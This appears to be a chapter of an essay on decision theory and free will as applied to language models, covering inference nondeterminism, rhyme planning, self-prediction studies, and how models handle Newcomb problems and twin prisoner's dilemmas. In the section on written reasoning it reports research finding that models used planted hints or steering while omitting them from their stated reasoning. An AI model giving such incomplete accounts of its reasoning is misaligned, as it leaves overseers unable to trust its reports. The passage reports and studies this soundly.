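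Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children and be miserable. One reader objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same, since the father's own existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that the choice was the same.

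Another reader's example is harder for CDT. Three identical autopilots control an aeroplane by majority vote, so none can change the result when the other two agree. Schwarz considered a version in which three human pilots with the same information vote on whether to continue or divert. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something had gone wrong. So it seems that under CDT each pilot should vote to divert, even when all three would do better to continue. Schwarz called this perplexing at first glance and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

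## Language models as deterministic decision-makers

The deterministic twins in these arguments are imaginary, but a company that offers a language model runs many copies of one program. Whether two copies give the same answer to the same request depends on how the program produces its text.

### Where chance comes in

Training a language model fixes a large set of numbers called weights. To produce the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, the model combines these weights with the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If someone describes a job offer and asks for a one-word answer, the model might give "accept" 70%, "decline" 25% and all other tokens 5%. The calculation up to this point requires no randomness.

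A separate step, called sampling, then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. The system adds the token to the text and repeats the process. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, which engineers call setting the temperature to zero. The operator can also fix the seed of the pseudorandom number generator, so that it produces the same draws every time. In theory, either method makes the whole system a deterministic program.

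In practice, identical requests can still get different answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces this to the way computers add. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
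- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the second sum is 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

The total a computer gets depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions behind one person's answer depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because graphics chips do many additions at once and some parts of the chip happen to finish first. But when Thinking Machines had a chip multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, the result was identical every time.

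Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". Thinking Machines then rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten version is slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, try to reduce the rounding instead, by storing the weights in a short format but calculating with more digits.

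The server is deterministic if its input includes every request it is handling, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. One user's request alone may not determine the response to it, just as a description of the solar system alone would not have determined what the woman who noticed the star did.

### Whether this variation matters for choice

Rounding does not make a model's answer any more of a choice, because it changes the next token only when two candidates are almost tied. Which candidate is picked then depends on how many other people are using the server.

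Sampling can have a larger effect, since it sometimes picks an option with a probability of 25%. But suppose doubling the salary raises the probability of "accept" from 70% to 95%. The salary then influences the answer through the probabilities, and the random draw adds only noise. If the model compares the two jobs at all, it can do so just as well without the random draw.

The variation does matter to anyone trying to predict a model by running a copy, because the copy reveals the probabilities but not the draw. It also changes the problem of the deterministic twins. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an online research note, describes two copies of a model that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both defect, each gets nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. With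 the same weights and prompt, the copies have effectively the same probability p of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects. If the draws are independent, each copy's expected score is:

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 + (1 − p)² × 0 = p

So both copies do best if p, the probability that each cooperates, is 1. The case for cooperating with a twin still holds when the copies sample their actions, although they now share a probability of cooperating instead of an action.

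### Planning a rhyme

McCarthy's criterion for choosing is that a system compares the results of its options. A list of token probabilities does not show that a model does this, because a table of how often words follow one another would also produce such a list. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for representations of different options.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In their main example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". As Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported, the model already represented "rabbit" at the break between the lines. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity representing "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added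 activity representing "green" there, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The planned word therefore helped cause the line that led up to it.

Another team complained, in a project report on the funding site Manifund, that Anthropic's evidence for this came from a single prompt. Their paper *What's the Plan?* (2026) used a simpler intervention on many models and found that it could change the rhyme a model was going to use. It could also change a model's answer to a question, such as "whale". Planning matters there too, because a model that is going to say "whale" has to write "a" before it, not "an".

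These experiments show that a model can settle on how a line will end and then find words that lead there, but not that it drafts one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit" and keeps the better one. The model is more like a poet who starts with a rhyme in mind than like greedy John, who compares two sums of money.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They typically list some options, predict what each would lead to and end with a verdict, so the text appears to show McCarthy's mechanism. The text can also affect the answer, because the model uses everything it has written so far to compute the next token.

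A model's written reasoning may omit what produced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. When Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models towards wrong answers, the models often justified those answers without mentioning the steering. *What's the Plan?* infers that the model must have had the suggested answer in view before it began to write. If so, the written reasoning defended an answer that the model had already reached. In classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

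Written reasoning may still affect a model's answer even if it leaves out a hint that the model used. A woman explaining why she took a job may not mention that a friend recommended it, but the salary comparison she does mention may still have influenced her. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their answers help others predict what those models will do. A more direct test is to change one of the written steps and see whether the answer changes. It is likely to change in a long calculation, because the model needs the intermediate results, but it may well stay the same in a multiple-choice question with a planted hint. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence of deliberation only where the answer depends on it.

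### Whether a model can predict its own answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested in *Looking Inward* whether models know things about their own behaviour that nobody could learn from outside. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without writing out any reasoning, something about its response, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

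Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Since this improvement could have come from the examples alone, they also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

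| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

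Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why self-prediction fails for long outputs. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they would have had to compose the story first. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting when a user's hints or follow-up questions would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

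If the suggestion is right, the model predicts its answer by producing it. Liu and Price's hotel guest similarly predicts whether he will order toast by deciding whether to have some. Such self-prediction is compatible with the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, because the model has no forecast until it has settled on an answer.

Critics doubt that the models introspect at all. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one might predict itself better than the other can simply because its own behaviour is easier for it to learn. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, but denies that this shows awareness of their own processing. It cites a test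 by Laine and colleagues that comes closer to predicting a choice. Each model had to predict which of two decision rules it would use when both fitted a scenario equally well, and every model did only slightly better than chance.

Later tests have produced conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier that saw only the numbers encoding the input did as well as the model in the tests the paper examined. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models with two small models, Qwen3-8B and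 Llama-3.1-8B, and found no advantage for the self-trained ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models describe their behaviour across different situations in generic terms, and that more capable models do no better.

The results may conflict partly because the tests differ. Predicting one character of a short answer is a much narrower task than describing one's habits. The positive results support, at most, a limited ability to predict particular answers. A model without this ability could still choose, just as Lloyd chose his lunch from the menu even though his wife knew what he would have and he did not.

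### How models reason about Newcomb's problem

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an online post from early 2026, reports that they found models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a benchmark written mostly by Oesterheld, as having 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

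When Anthropic evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7, it also found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that had confounded wording. She thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17, so on those questions the model departed from both theories rather than showing a preference for FDT.

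The post from early 2026 describes an informal test of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then reduced the prize from a million dollars to $1,001 to see whether they would keep their answer when little was at stake. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and the author thought switching showed a lack of principle.

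The calculation suggests otherwise. If the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT now gives:

One box: 0.99 × 1,001 + 0.01 × 0 = 990.99

Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. FDT recommends the same if the prediction comes from a model of the agent's decision procedure, and CDT recommends both boxes at any accuracy. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to both boxes. Grok 4 got the same figures and still took one box, which none of the three theories supports at that accuracy. The prompt did not say how accurate the predictor was, so a model that assumed a perfect one could have stayed with one box without being inconsistent.

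The author also asked about a case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. All the models that answered chose to smoke. This fits FDT, but it also fits EDT if one accepts Eells and Jeffrey's defence. The author acknowledges that the models may also be repeating their training data. One commenter proposed that models take one box because they know they are predictable programs. The author replied that models normally run with sampling switched on, though the probabilities of their answers are still predictable.

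A model's recommendations in a discussion are only indirect evidence of what it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The researchers collected ten decisions in each condition. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but never when it was 100%.

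The models' written reasoning suggests why they differ. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as something it could not influence, as CDT does. Others took the score as the probability, x, that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, whatever they did themselves. With the payoffs from the game between two copies, cooperating is then worth x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when x is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. Defecting is then worth 2(1 − x), so cooperating is better only when x is above 75%.

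Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs, and the models' behaviour changed in fairly predictable ways. This is some evidence that the models compare outcomes, since the lookup table for noughts and crosses failed this kind of test. But three of the models sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, which weakens this evidence because they had nothing to calculate with.

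Training can also shift these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that after reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself, the model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory. A plausible reason is that such training reinforces whichever action scored better. In any single game, defecting earns a copy one more point than cooperating, whatever the other copy does. Yet each copy's expected score equals its probability of cooperating, so training that pushes this probability towards zero leaves both copies worse off.

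### Martela's case for functional free will

In 2025, Frank Martela applied List's three conditions to agents built on language models and argued that some of these agents have what he calls functional free will. In his sense, an agent has alternative possibilities if internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, give it more than one real option (ZME Science, *Does AI have free will?*).

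His two examples are Voyager, an existing agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, defends a similar view of language models themselves, based on how they respond to reasons.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, are more sceptical. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own and no autonomous agency. On this view, talk of its intentions describes the structure of the task and the text, so ChatGPT does not meet the condition of intentional agency.

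The objection is stronger against a chatbot answering a question than against Voyager, which keeps a record of what it has learned and tries another approach when a plan fails. The objection also relies on too strict a standard for choice. The chess program did not set its own goal of winning, but it still picks its moves by comparing them. A system that pursues only goals it got from others can choose its means but not its ends, which matters when people ask who is responsible. The fictional drone adds little to Martela's case, because its author decided what goes on inside it. With Voyager, by contrast, one can change the goal or the obstacles and see whether the plan changes to suit.

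### What does the deciding

Martela and his critics may also disagree because they mean different things by "the model", which can refer to the weights, a single run or the character that the text presents.

A language model's weights by themselves are a file. They determine how any run would respond to any text, but they compare nothing until a computer uses them. The same weights may be used at the same time to help one user accept a job and another turn one down. The weights themselves have made neither decision, just as a chess program makes no move while nobody is running it.

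A run begins with a prompt and ends with an answer. Any comparison of options would happen during the run, either in the calculation behind each token or in the written reasoning, so the run is the best candidate for the thing that chooses.

It is harder to say whether the character chooses. If someone asks for a story in which Maria turns down a job, the run selects the words, but nobody declines a job, because Maria's decision is fictional. If the prompt instead tells the model to answer recruiters for a real Maria, and software sends whatever it writes, the same words do decline a job. If the instruction "find the highest salary" produces one reply and "stay close to her parents" produces another, the goals in the prompt affect what happens. The character then describes the goals that guide the run, as "greedy" describes what guides John, so it need not count as a second chooser.

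Kundu and colleagues observe that two agents are exact copies only if they share the base model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions. Two runs with the same weights but different instructions may be no more likely to make the same decision than two strangers. This dependence on instructions may partly explain why models describe themselves so vaguely, since few specific descriptions would be true of the same weights under every set of instructions.

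In an agent like Voyager, one run may store a plan that dozens of later runs carry out, so the decision belongs to the whole system, including its memory, rather than to any single run. If the company that supplies the language model replaced the weights, the agent would still follow the plan it had stored.
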